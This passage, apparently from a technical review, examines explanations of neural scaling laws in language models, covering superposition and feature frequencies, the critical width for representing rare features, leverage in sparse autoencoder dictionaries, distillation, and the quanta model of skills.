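The exponents measured for sparse autoencoder latents are all 1.5 or lower. If those measurements are even roughly right for features, language models are in the range where the rule predicts a loss exponent of 1, and the uncertain part of the rule does not matter for them.

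### The evidence from language models

To test this on real models, Liu and colleagues needed features they could list and count, so they used tokens. A language model's final matrix, the language-model head, has one vector of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final activations. A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the width m is typically in the thousands, so the vectors must overlap if the model represents all the tokens.

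In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the vectors in the head did not show the split expected in weak superposition, where about m vectors are long and the rest are near zero. Their mean squared overlaps were close to 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α near 1, for which the rule predicts a width exponent of 1.

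The first of these measurements is more informative than the second. A mean squared overlap of 1/m shows that the head assigns directions to far more tokens than it has dimensions, which rules out weak superposition there. It does not show that training packed the vectors well, because random vectors have the same mean squared overlap.

Language models train on cross-entropy, whereas the toy model uses squared error, but this probably makes little difference to the exponent. If a model's predictions are otherwise right, small random errors in the token scores raise the cross-entropy by about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability. So the loss from small overlaps is still proportional to their squares.

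Liu and colleagues then fitted the models' losses as the sum of a term that falls with width and a remainder that does not depend on it. The width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent from Chinchilla, a DeepMind study of how loss depends on model size and training data. In that study, loss falls with parameter count with an exponent of about 0.35, and parameter count grows with width $m$ roughly as $m^{2.5}$. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

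Both values are about two standard errors below 1, so the agreement is good but not exact. Weak superposition fits far worse, because α would have to be about 1.9 to produce an exponent of 0.91, and a single token would then make up more than half of all text.

### Separating width from depth

Wider language models usually have more layers too. If the loss also falls with depth, a fit that includes only width attributes part of that improvement to width. This error may not change the fitted exponent. Suppose one part of the loss is proportional to 1/m and another to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, and designers increase m and ℓ in proportion. The total is then proportional to 1/m, regardless of how large each part is.

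Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the effects of width and depth using about 200 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from the Chinchilla study. They fitted the loss as a sum of power laws in width, depth and the amount of training data, plus a constant. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, closer to 1 than the earlier estimates. The data exponent was 0.30 ± 0.01, and the depth exponent was a much less certain 1.2 ± 0.3. On average, the fitted losses differed from the real ones by 0.4%. This fit is better evidence for the width law than the original one because it accounts for depth.

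Their explanation of the depth term does not involve feature frequencies. In Pythia models, most middle layers change the activations by similar small amounts, which shrink roughly as 1/ℓ as the model's depth ℓ grows. The changes made by neighbouring layers are only weakly correlated. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that the layers behave like many noisy estimates of the same thing, whose errors partly cancel when the network adds them up. Averaging ℓ independent errors leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this account does not explain why the layers are so similar, and looks for the cause in how attention works.

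### Do frequencies change only the coefficient?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results into one formula for the loss of a large, well-trained language model:

$$L = L_0 + c_m\, m^{-1} + c_\ell\, \ell^{-1} + c_\tau\, \tau^{-1/3}$$

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove. Liu and Gore argue that the three exponents are the same for all current language models, and that the details of the data and architecture mainly change the coefficients. On this view, unequal feature frequencies change the coefficient $c_m$, and therefore the loss at a given width, but they don't change how fast that loss falls as the network widens.

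For a fixed number of parameters, the formula puts the best ratio of width to depth at $c_m / 2c_\ell$, which is about 64 for Chinchilla. Any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss, the part a better model could remove, by less than 5%. At the best ratio, the width term is twice the depth term. If the developer also splits compute optimally between model size and training data, the training, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The width term, which comes from interference between features, would then account for a third of the reducible loss.

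The data support some terms of the formula better than others. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models, close to the predicted 1/3. For width and depth, they fixed both exponents at 1 and fitted two coefficients and a constant to only six Pythia models, and they describe this evidence as less conclusive. The combined formula also fits a third model family, Farseer, well, but width is exactly proportional to depth in those models, so the fit cannot separate their contributions.

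The claim about frequencies has weaker support than the claim about the exponents. Liu and Gore base it on the toy networks, and they leave measuring the coefficients under controlled changes to the training data for future work. The coefficients differ between Pythia and Chinchilla, but the uncertainties are large, and the models also differ in architecture, training settings and data.

Liu and Gore also discuss the more common view, in which power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. One such theory uses the statistics of language to predict how loss falls with the amount of training data. It predicts exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which match early training, but the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the two views may describe different stages of training. If so, frequencies could set the exponents early on, when the model's predictions are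 still spread over many tokens.

### Tokens are not features

Shi and colleagues object that the language-model evidence uses tokens in place of features and covers only the head. Liu and colleagues did not measure the intermediate layers, where features such as "this text is in Welsh" would be. Shi and colleagues argue that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network".

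Replacing tokens with autoencoder latents would not change the predicted exponent, since the rule gives 1 for all the frequency curves measured on latents. But if nearly any frequency curve leads to the same exponent, we can learn very little about the features from observing that exponent, and we cannot use it to confirm that they follow Zipf's law.

A 1/m law could also arise without interference. In the explanation of the depth term, averaging independent errors produces an inverse law without any overlapping features. Errors spread over many neurons could average out in a similar way as a layer widens, so a matching exponent is not enough to identify the cause.

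Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. One version of the test would involve training models of several widths on artificial text with different values of α. As α increases from 1.1 to 1.5, the width exponent should stay near 1 if the models are in strong superposition, but rise from 0.1 to 0.5 if they drop rare features. Above α = 1.5, the exponent should also rise under strong superposition, reaching 2 at α = 2. To link the loss to interference, the experiment would also have to measure overlaps inside the network and check that they account for the size of the change in loss.

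## When does a network represent even its rarest features?

A network represents every feature, however rare, once its layer is wide enough. This critical width depends mainly on E, the number of features active at once. For n equal features, it is about E log(n/E). Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, because the rarest features are the last to be assigned a vector, but they also lower the loss. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from settings where frequencies are much less unequal than those of autoencoder latents in language models.

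### Two groups of identical features

Guo and colleagues trained the standard toy model on 10,000 features of equal importance and frequency, with an average of 50 active per input, and varied the model's width. They drew each active feature's value uniformly between 0 and 2. Every feature started with a random vector of length 1, and training used no weight decay, so only the loss could shrink the vectors.

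In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. One group had vectors with lengths around 1, and the other had vectors with lengths near 0. This is partial representation. In wide networks, every feature had a vector of nearly the same length, which is full representation. The critical width is the smallest width at which the features form a single group.

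A network that represents only some of its features can still have strong superposition. The networks always represented more than m features, and the number of features per dimension peaked near the critical width. The fraction of features represented rose smoothly to 1 as the width grew, whereas networks with two features switch abruptly.

### The balance that sets the critical width

Dropping a feature of frequency p adds about 4p/3 to the loss, since the average squared value of an active feature here is 4/3. This increase does not depend on the width.

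The cost of keeping the feature comes from interference, which has a variance of about 4E/3m. On most inputs the feature is inactive and its readout should be zero, so the network uses a negative bias to silence the noise. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about n/E to one, so the bias has to be large, at about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/E)}$ standard deviations of the noise. When the feature is active, the same bias makes its readout too small. A longer vector can correct this on average but not for every value, and about a quarter of the squared bias remains as error. The cost of keeping the feature is then roughly

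$$p \cdot \frac{1}{4} \cdot 2\ln\frac{n}{E} \cdot \frac{4E}{3m} = p\,\frac{2E}{3m}\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

This equals the cost of dropping it when m is half of E ln(n/E). But a kept feature also adds noise to every other readout, which doubles the cost of including the last one. The critical width is therefore

$$m^* \approx E \ln\frac{n}{E}$$

For 10,000 features, the formula gives a critical width of about 69 at E = 10 and 265 at E = 50. In the experiments with E = 50, networks of width 350 and above represented every feature. The critical width depends much less on the number of features than on the number active at once. At E = 50, going from 10,000 features to a million would raise it only from 265 to 495.

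The formula's leading constant is less reliable than the rest. It depends on how much active values vary. The formula predicts that more variation raises the critical width, but in the trained networks more variation lowered it. Guo and colleagues predicted the correct direction only when they solved their approximation numerically instead of taking its limiting form.

The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements. Recovering k nonzero entries out of n requires on the order of k log(n/k) random measurements. So the width at which a network starts to represent every feature is close to the width at which a fixed set of random directions becomes decodable.

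### Loss on either side

Well below the critical width, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. This loss falls slowly as width increases and doubles if twice as many features are active. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference and follows the 1/m law. Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many features to read out and twice as much noise in each readout.

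A network can represent every feature and still represent them inaccurately. In the limiting formulas, the loss at the critical width is half that of a network that represents nothing. With 10,000 features and E = 50, the width would have to be about 1,000 to reduce the loss to 13% of that baseline.

In this regime, the trained networks did slightly better than the theory predicted. The theory treats interference as Gaussian noise, but training arranged the vectors so that large positive interference was rarer than a Gaussian distribution implies. Negative interference on an inactive feature does no harm, because the ReLU turns it into zero. The networks' advantage over the prediction disappears when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

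### Adding unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues then gave the features power-law frequencies and kept the number of active features fixed. Their main example has α = 0.2 and E = 10. With that exponent, the most frequent of 10,000 features occurs about five times as often as the average feature, and the rarest occurs about 0.8 times as often as the average.

As the width grew, the networks tended to represent features in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. The critical width now depends on the rarest features, and it rose with α because rarity reduces the gain from giving a feature a vector but not the noise in the readout.

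However, loss fell as α increased, which the approximation that worked for equal features doesn't predict. That approximation assumes that every represented feature overlaps with the others by the same average amount. Only the number of active features should then matter, as in the 1/m law, and the experiments held that number fixed. The fall in loss therefore means that the network treats its represented features differently.

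The leverage score measures this difference. Take the vectors of all represented features, rescale each to length 1, and put them in a matrix $\tilde W$. The leverage score of feature i is

$$h_i = \frac{W_i^T (\tilde W \tilde W^T)^{-1} W_i}{\|W_i\|^2}$$

These scores add up to m, as do the unrescaled scores that bound the capacity shares, so each score can be read as the number of dimensions its feature occupies. A dropped feature has a score of 0 by convention. If ten features share one direction and no other feature overlaps it, each has a score of 1/10. In general, the squared cosines between a feature's vector and all the others add up to about $1/h_i - 1$, so a feature with a higher score receives less noise.

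In the trained networks, more frequent features had higher leverage scores. A simplified calculation shows why this helps. If the loss from feature i is proportional to $p_i/h_i$ and the scores $h_i$ must add up to m, the total loss is lowest when $h_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$, so a feature that is four times as frequent gets twice the score. At α = 0.2, this gives a loss only about 1% lower than equal scores would.

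Guo and colleagues' calculation assumes small departures from equal frequencies. It predicts that the loss falls in proportion to the sum of the squared departures. It also correctly predicts whether leverage scores, vector lengths and biases rise or fall with frequency, but it overestimates how much they change. Even at α = 0.2, the frequencies are too skewed for the calculation to be accurate.

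### How far the result extends

Measured values of the exponent α for autoencoder latents range from about 0.6 to 1.2. Among 10,000 features, the most frequent is 6 times as frequent as the rarest at α = 0.2 and 10,000 times as frequent at α = 1. At α = 1, the square-root rule would cut the loss by about 60%, but in a network of width 1,000 it would give each of the 25 most frequent features more than one dimension, which is impossible.

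The transition still occurs when frequencies are too skewed for the detailed theory to hold. Guo and colleagues found that the transition stayed well defined up to an exponent α of about 1. At α = 2, vector lengths varied continuously with frequency even in narrow networks, so there were no longer two groups to merge.

The tests at high exponents are less informative than they may seem. No frequency can exceed 1, so with 10,000 features, α can be at most 0.70 at E = 50 and just under 1 at E = 10. To test steeper curves, Guo and colleagues set E to 1, although their theory assumes that many features are active at once. Nobody has yet tested the critical-width formula with both an exponent near 1 and hundreds of active features, which is roughly what researchers find in language models using autoencoders.

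### Do frequent features have longer or shorter vectors?

Guo and colleagues found that, among represented features, more frequent ones had shorter vectors. Liu and colleagues had found that more frequent features were more likely to have vectors longer than 1.

The result of Guo and colleagues follows from how the network filters noise. A frequent feature has more room and therefore less noise, so it needs a less negative bias. A longer vector compensates for what the bias removes, so with a less negative bias the vector can be shorter.

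Liu and colleagues observed the opposite in networks trained with weight growth. Weight growth pulls all features towards length 1 with equal strength, while the training signal is weaker for rare features. If the loss alone favoured a length of 1.1 for a common feature and 1.2 for a rare one, a strong enough pull could hold the rare feature near 1 and leave the common one near 1.1, reversing their order.

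This probably explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Under weight growth, the lengths formed two clusters, one on each side of 1. The vectors in the lower cluster may belong to features that the network would have dropped without the pull. If so, comparing the clusters amounts to comparing represented features with unrepresented ones, and the studies agree that networks represent frequent features first. But the number of vectors longer than 1 grew roughly as m²/2, while in the limiting theory of Guo and colleagues, the number of represented features grows in proportion to m. Training the same networks with several strengths of weight growth would show whether the order reverses as this account predicts.

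The length of a feature's vector is a poor guide to how often the feature occurs, because the relation between length and frequency among represented features depends on the training method.

The length of a feature's vector is also a poor guide to its share of capacity. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the capacity shares add up to the full width, each feature's share is its squared length divided by a number that measures how crowded its part of the space is. A frequent feature can therefore have a shorter vector but a larger share than a rarer one, if it lies in a less crowded part. The researchers report that the same relation holds when frequencies differ, but the frequencies in their plotted example range from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the rarest feature is active on a tenth of inputs, so the example provides little evidence about rare features.

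### Uneven leverage in released dictionaries

Uneven leverage has a cost. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compared the average squared interference under the best linear readout with the Welch bound, the lowest value possible. The ratio is

$$R = \frac{m}{n(n-m)}\left(\sum_i \frac{1}{h_i} - n\right)$$

and it equals 1 only when every feature has the same leverage score. This does not contradict the finding that uneven leverage lowers the loss. The ratio counts every pair of features equally, whereas the training loss gives more weight to errors on features that are often active. A network trained on unequal features should accept more interference on average to get less of it where it matters most.

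Released dictionaries have uneven leverage. Borobia and colleagues measured 24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 weight matrices from the layers of a language model. All 40 had ratios between 1.006 and 1.202, while sets of random directions in the same number of dimensions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The highest ratio came from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, an open language model whose last layer had a ratio of only 1.018.

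The unevenness seems to come from what the model has learned. Borobia and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, with autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of it. The autoencoders for the random copy had lower ratios in all ten layers, between 1.004 and 1.007. The control is well chosen, but it covers only one model.

These measurements are consistent with frequent features having more room, but they do not test it, because Borobia and colleagues used only the weights and did not measure how often each latent fires. Unequal frequency is not the only possible cause of uneven leverage either. In small networks that they trained themselves, switching from a loss based on fourth powers of the errors to one based on squares raised the ratio from about 1 to between 19 and 32, mainly by making some vectors much shorter than others.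 (They rescaled the released dictionaries' vectors to equal length, so this particular cause does not apply there.)

Correlating latents' firing rates with their leverage scores would be a simple test, but dictionaries complicate it. When several latents split a common feature, they also split the space it occupies in the model, so each can have a low score even if that space is large. Dead latents also affect the scores of the others.

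### Narrow students of a larger model

The nearest thing to a test in language models comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". If the student is too small, its loss stops falling at some floor. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) attribute this floor to features that do not fit into the student's narrower layers.

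Sarkar and Deka's theory closely resembles that of Guo and colleagues. A student represents its most important features, up to a fixed number per dimension, and its loss is the total importance of the features it leaves out. The critical width is again E ln(n/E). To estimate it for Pythia-410M, a model of width 1,024, Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers. In the middle layer, about 28,700 latents fired often enough to count (n), and 218 were active on an average token (E). These values give a critical width of about 1,065 and room for 27 features per dimension.

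They then trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher and measured how far each student's predictions remained from the teacher's.

| Student width | Features dropped, according to the theory | Final loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

The theory predicts the order of the students correctly, but so would almost any theory in which larger models do better, since the narrowest student had 18 million parameters and the widest had 405 million. Sarkar and Deka explain 99.3% of the variance by multiplying the predicted losses by a fitted constant and adding a fitted baseline. This fit uses two free parameters for five data points, and a smooth power law with a constant fits those points equally well.

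The experiment does not show a transition, because every student was narrower than the critical width. That width was calculated rather than observed, although Guo and colleagues cite the experiment as finding a floor below it. The calculated value also depends on the autoencoder. If a stronger sparsity penalty had halved the number of active latents without changing how many were alive, the critical width would have been about 610, and two of the students would have been wider than that.

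The widest student, at width 1,024, has the same architecture as the teacher, so an exact copy of the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero. Sarkar and Deka say that its remaining loss of 0.586 is consistent with the teacher itself being too narrow for all its features, but this loss must come from the student's training, which lasted 30,000 steps. If limited training accounts for all the loss at this width, it may also account for a good part of the loss at the other widths, and the amount may differ from one width to another.

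The theory also assumes that a student perfectly reproduces the features it keeps. But in the limiting theory of Guo and colleagues, interference among kept features accounts for much of the loss near the critical width and all of it at that width.

Sarkar and Deka also checked which concepts survived in the students, using linear classifiers for six properties, such as whether a text was French, legal or about sports. The classifiers' accuracy differed between the narrowest student and the teacher by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They conclude that the floor comes from losing thousands of fine-grained features rather than any recognisable ability. This fits the idea that networks represent frequent features first, but all six properties are broad. Testing whether the rarest features are the ones that disappear would require the same classifiers for concepts of known, low frequency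 at each width.

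## Can a power law over skills explain neural scaling laws?

A power law over skills, with exponent α, can produce a scaling law. If a network learns skills in order of how often they are used, and each skill needs its own fixed block of parameters, the loss falls as a power of the parameter count with exponent α − 1. Networks trained on artificial tasks of this kind behave roughly as predicted. The evidence from language models is weak, because nobody has a list of their skills and different measurements imply values of α from about 1.1 to 1.6.

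### Three hypotheses and a derivation

Michaud and colleagues note that continuing "2534 + 7261 =" requires addition, and continuing a conversation between two physicists requires some physics. They hypothesize that prediction breaks up into many such discrete pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network's performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. They also assume that some quanta reduce the loss more than others and that well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first, so a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one plus more. Finally, they hypothesize that the frequencies at which quanta are used follow a power law.

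Suppose that a prediction relying on a quantum has loss b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the n most used quanta then has an expected loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_n - a \propto n^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

for α above 1. This is the same sum that gives the loss from dropped features in weak superposition. Letting b be larger for rarer quanta adds a logarithmic factor but keeps the exponent.

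Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum needs the same number of parameters, C, so a network with N parameters can learn N/C quanta. Its reducible loss is then proportional to $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$. For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains τ examples of it. With D examples, the last quantum learned, the nth, satisfies $D p_n = \tau$, so n grows as $D^{1/\alpha}$ and the reducible loss falls as $D^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. At α = 1.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

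With equal blocks, quanta cannot share parameters. Each quantum either gets its own block or is dropped, and a rare one takes as many parameters to store as a common one. The predicted exponent depends heavily on this assumption. If later quanta reused parts of earlier ones, so that the k-th needed parameters in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, then n would grow as N² and the parameter exponent would double.

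*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to argue that more expressive architectures scale better because they can learn more tasks with the same parameters and data. The original theory treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, although in practice more of one can make up for less of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) addresses this gap by deriving a joint law in which both limit the number of quanta learned. Both papers apply the theory's hypotheses, so they provide little independent evidence for them.

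### A task made of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task, multitask sparse parity. Each input has 100 task bits and 500 control bits, only one of which is on. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and the answer is whether the number of ones among that subtask's three task bits is odd or even. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

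The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and were trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on a single subtask stayed high up to a certain size and then dropped sharply. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly as a power law.

The exponents matched the predictions less well when α varied. The parameter exponent was below α − 1 for flatter frequency curves and above it for steeper ones, and the data exponent was well above the prediction for flatter curves. The number of subtasks learned did grow with data about as predicted, if we include those learned after training would normally stop. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the optimiser's settings also changed the parameter exponent on this task. So the frequencies alone do not determine the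 exponent, even on a task where they are known.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work proved versions of the prediction for this task, for associative memories and for regression on labels produced by a two-layer network. These results show that the mechanism works when the data have the right structure, but they don't show whether language has that structure.

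### The exponent in language models

For language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The losses of the first six models followed a power law in parameters with an exponent of 0.083. The researchers left out the seventh model, which did not fit. With an exponent of 0.083, halving the loss would take over 4,000 times as many parameters. If the theory is right, α is 1.083.

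That fit assumes that the loss would eventually fall to zero, but the theory includes a constant, a, that no amount of learning removes. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the same six models with a constant, which nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold. An extra parameter always helps a fit to six points, but this one is part of the theory, so the higher exponent is the better estimate. It implies an α of about 1.16.

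Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the standard formula to the Chinchilla data and obtained still higher exponents, 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The quanta model derives both exponents from one α, so a parameter exponent of 0.35 should come with a data exponent of about 0.26 rather than the measured 0.37.

| Measurement | Exponent of the loss | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, parameters, no constant | 0.083 | 1.08 |
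| Pythia, parameters, with a constant | about 0.16 | about 1.16 |
| Chinchilla, parameters | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| Chinchilla, data | 0.37 | 1.58 |

Michaud and colleagues also compared the two exponents across many earlier studies and found the results too scattered to support or contradict the model.

### Finding quanta from gradients

A direct test requires the frequencies of the quanta themselves. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by clustering tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

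They clustered 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability of at least 90%, leaving out many that the model could have predicted by copying from earlier in the text. Many of the clusters were coherent. For example, one contained numbers that continued a numbered sequence. In most clusters, the predicted token was always the same, but it was usually predictable for the same reason each time.

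If each cluster is a quantum, its size estimates how often the quantum is used. The clustering method requires choosing the number of clusters, so they plotted size against rank for many choices and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves. The slope was 1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with 1.08, 1.16 and 1.35.

The method also has a known bias toward low exponents. On the parity task, it gave about 1.1 when the true exponent was 1.4. If it understates the exponent for language too, the true value is even further from the 1.08 predicted from the Pythia fit. The choice of tokens is also a problem. According to the theory, the smallest model predicts these tokens well because it has already learned the quanta they need. The scaling law comes from the quanta it has not learned, and the sample provides almost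 no information about those.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta have to be discovered after the fact and often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise. It also criticises the assumption that skills contribute independently. Michaud and colleagues concede that this assumption may be wrong, since some skills probably depend on others.

### One quantum per token, or many?

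On the parity task, each answer depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and those that depend on several quanta polygenic. The loss on a monogenic token should fall abruptly at one model size. They found such tokens in the Pythia results, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes.

The derivation can still hold when tokens are polygenic, meaning that their loss depends on several quanta. If each quantum lowers a token's loss by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the average loss is still a sum over missing quanta, and the exponent is unchanged. But polygenic tokens undermine the clustering, which puts every token in exactly one group.

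The larger problem is that polygenic quanta are hard to tell apart from no quanta at all, because a smooth curve could be the sum of many small jumps or could just be smooth. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They add that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

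Newer evidence supports some discreteness. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This makes hidden jumps more plausible, but it is far from showing that jumps account for the whole scaling law.

### Converting between width and parameters

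Liu and colleagues' strong-superposition account predicts how loss falls with width $m$, while the quanta model predicts how it falls with parameter count. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grows roughly as $m^{2.52}$, so multiplying a parameter exponent by 2.52 gives the corresponding width exponent for that family.

| Account or measurement | Parameter exponent | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|
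| Quanta, α = 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Quanta, α = 1.24 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Quanta, α = 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Strong superposition, α up to 1.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Chinchilla models | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The accounts agree at α = 1.4, so a width exponent near 1 does not by itself rule out the quanta model. But the quanta model needs a particular, rather high value of α to produce that exponent, which counts against it, whereas strong superposition gives about the right exponent for almost any frequency curve in the measured range.

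The conversion also distinguishes the quanta model from weak superposition, although both drop rare items. The number of features stored in weak superposition grows with m, whereas the number of skills in the quanta model grows with N. At α = 1.2, doubling the width of a Chinchilla-like model would cut the reducible loss by 13% under weak superposition and 29% under the quanta model.

### The objection from Zipf's law

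As α approaches 1, the quanta model's scaling exponents approach zero, and at exactly 1 the loss doesn't follow a power law, as in weak superposition. Word frequencies have an α near 1, yet language models do show power laws. If skills are distributed like words, the quanta model therefore fails to explain these power laws.

*Physics of Skill Learning* makes this objection and offers an alternative in which skills overlap. Each skill is a random direction in the network's parameter space, and the network improves at the skill as training moves its parameters in that direction. With more skills than parameters, progress on one skill can help or harm others. In simulations with 1,000 skills and α = 1, the parameter exponent was about 0.34, close to Chinchilla's. The exponent was above α − 1 throughout the range tested.

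I would not read much into the match with Chinchilla, since the fit covers fewer than 250 parameters and the directions are random. The comparison is still useful because it holds the skills and their frequencies fixed and changes only whether skills can share parameters, which is enough to raise the exponent from zero to a reasonable value.

A defender of quanta can reply that skills need not be distributed like words. The autoencoder measurements can't confirm or rule this out, because a latent is not a skill, but the measured exponents were all below the 1.35 needed to explain Chinchilla's parameter exponent.

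### Zipf's law in board games

Board games offer a test outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. Its playing strength grows as a power of network size. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions followed a power law with α between about 0.8 and 1.0.

The rules of the games largely explain this power law. If every position allowed b moves and no two sequences of moves led to the same position, there would be $b^d$ positions after d moves, each with frequency $b^{-d}$. The rank of such a position is also around $b^d$, so frequency is roughly one over rank. Random play also produced a power law.

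The networks predicted the winner most accurately from the most common positions, as the quanta model would suggest. This is striking because common positions come early in the game and are much harder for a conventional search program to evaluate, so frequency seems to have mattered more than difficulty. But the error rose smoothly with frequency rank, whereas the quanta model predicts a step between learned and unlearned positions. Neumann and Gros attribute this to positions not being independent skills. That is reasonable, but it means the smooth curve is not evidence for or against skills being learned discretely.

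They then changed how often trained Connect Four agents departed from their preferred moves, which changed how often the agents met each position. The exponent for playing strength also changed, but not in the linear relation that the quanta model predicts. Because the agents were already trained, the experiment concerns how much each position counts in a match and cannot show how frequency affects what a network learns.

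In two other games, Oware and Checkers, larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Pieces leave the board in these games, so many games end in the same few positions, which become very common. Larger Oware networks were better at these late positions but worse at openings, and the largest one got worse at openings later in training. These results contradict the quanta model, in which a larger network never lacks a common skill that a smaller one has. Neumann and Gros suspect self-play is the cause, because the correct answers for early positions keep shifting, so language models trained on fixed text may not have this problem.

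### Deriving scaling from the statistics of text

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) derives the quanta exponents without assuming anything about how networks learn. In the simplest version, a text is a series of statements, each giving one bit of information about one of infinitely many facts. The facts are independent, and their frequencies follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$. A reader cannot predict a fact's bit the first time it appears, but can every time after that. After $t$ statements, most facts with frequency above $1/t$ have appeared, and the total frequency of the rest is proportional to $t^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, which has the same exponent as the quanta model's scaling law for data.

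For more general sources, Dębowski proves that the two quanta exponents are upper limits on how fast the loss can fall. The limit for parameters constrains superposition, because a network that can hold N bits cannot store more than N unrelated one-bit facts, however it overlaps them. If language consisted of such facts with α = 1.1, no architecture could make the loss fall faster than $N^{-0.1}$ in the long run. The toy model of superposition avoids this limit because it has a separate vector of m weights for every feature, however narrow the layer is. A language model's final matrix has such a vector for every token, but not necessarily for every fact.

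The measured exponents exceed these limits, however. An estimate of how the information in text grows with its length, made with a compression program, implies an α of 1.25, which limits the exponents to 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Chinchilla's exponents are 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters. Either the estimate is inaccurate at this scale, or language is less like a list of unrelated facts than the theory assumes, or current models are too small to show their long-run exponents.

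Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent without any list of skills. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance (as $d^{-\beta}$) and how fast the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context (as $d^{-\gamma}$). With more data, a model can detect weaker correlations and so use longer contexts, which gives a data exponent of $\gamma/(2\beta)$. This formula, in which nothing was fitted to the loss curves, predicted exponents of 0.185 for simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the results from networks trained on each matched the predictions.

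This result is stronger than any the quanta model has produced for language. The quanta model could match the same exponents with α = 1.23 and 1.16, but only if α is chosen after the exponents are known. However, the theory behind this result covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and its tests used contexts of at most a few tens of tokens.

### Scaling without a power law in the data

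Barkeshli and colleagues removed the power law from the data. They built a graph of about 8,000 points with 50,000 random links, generated random walks on it and trained small transformers to predict each next step. All points were about equally common, yet the loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. If quanta were equally frequent, the loss should fall in a straight line as the network learns them. A power law over skills is therefore not necessary for a scaling law, though it may still be the cause in language.

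They also trained two-layer networks on increasingly realistic text. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for text from a model in which each token depends only on the one before, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 for real web text. All these texts derive from the same web data, so their token frequencies should be similar and can hardly explain the change.

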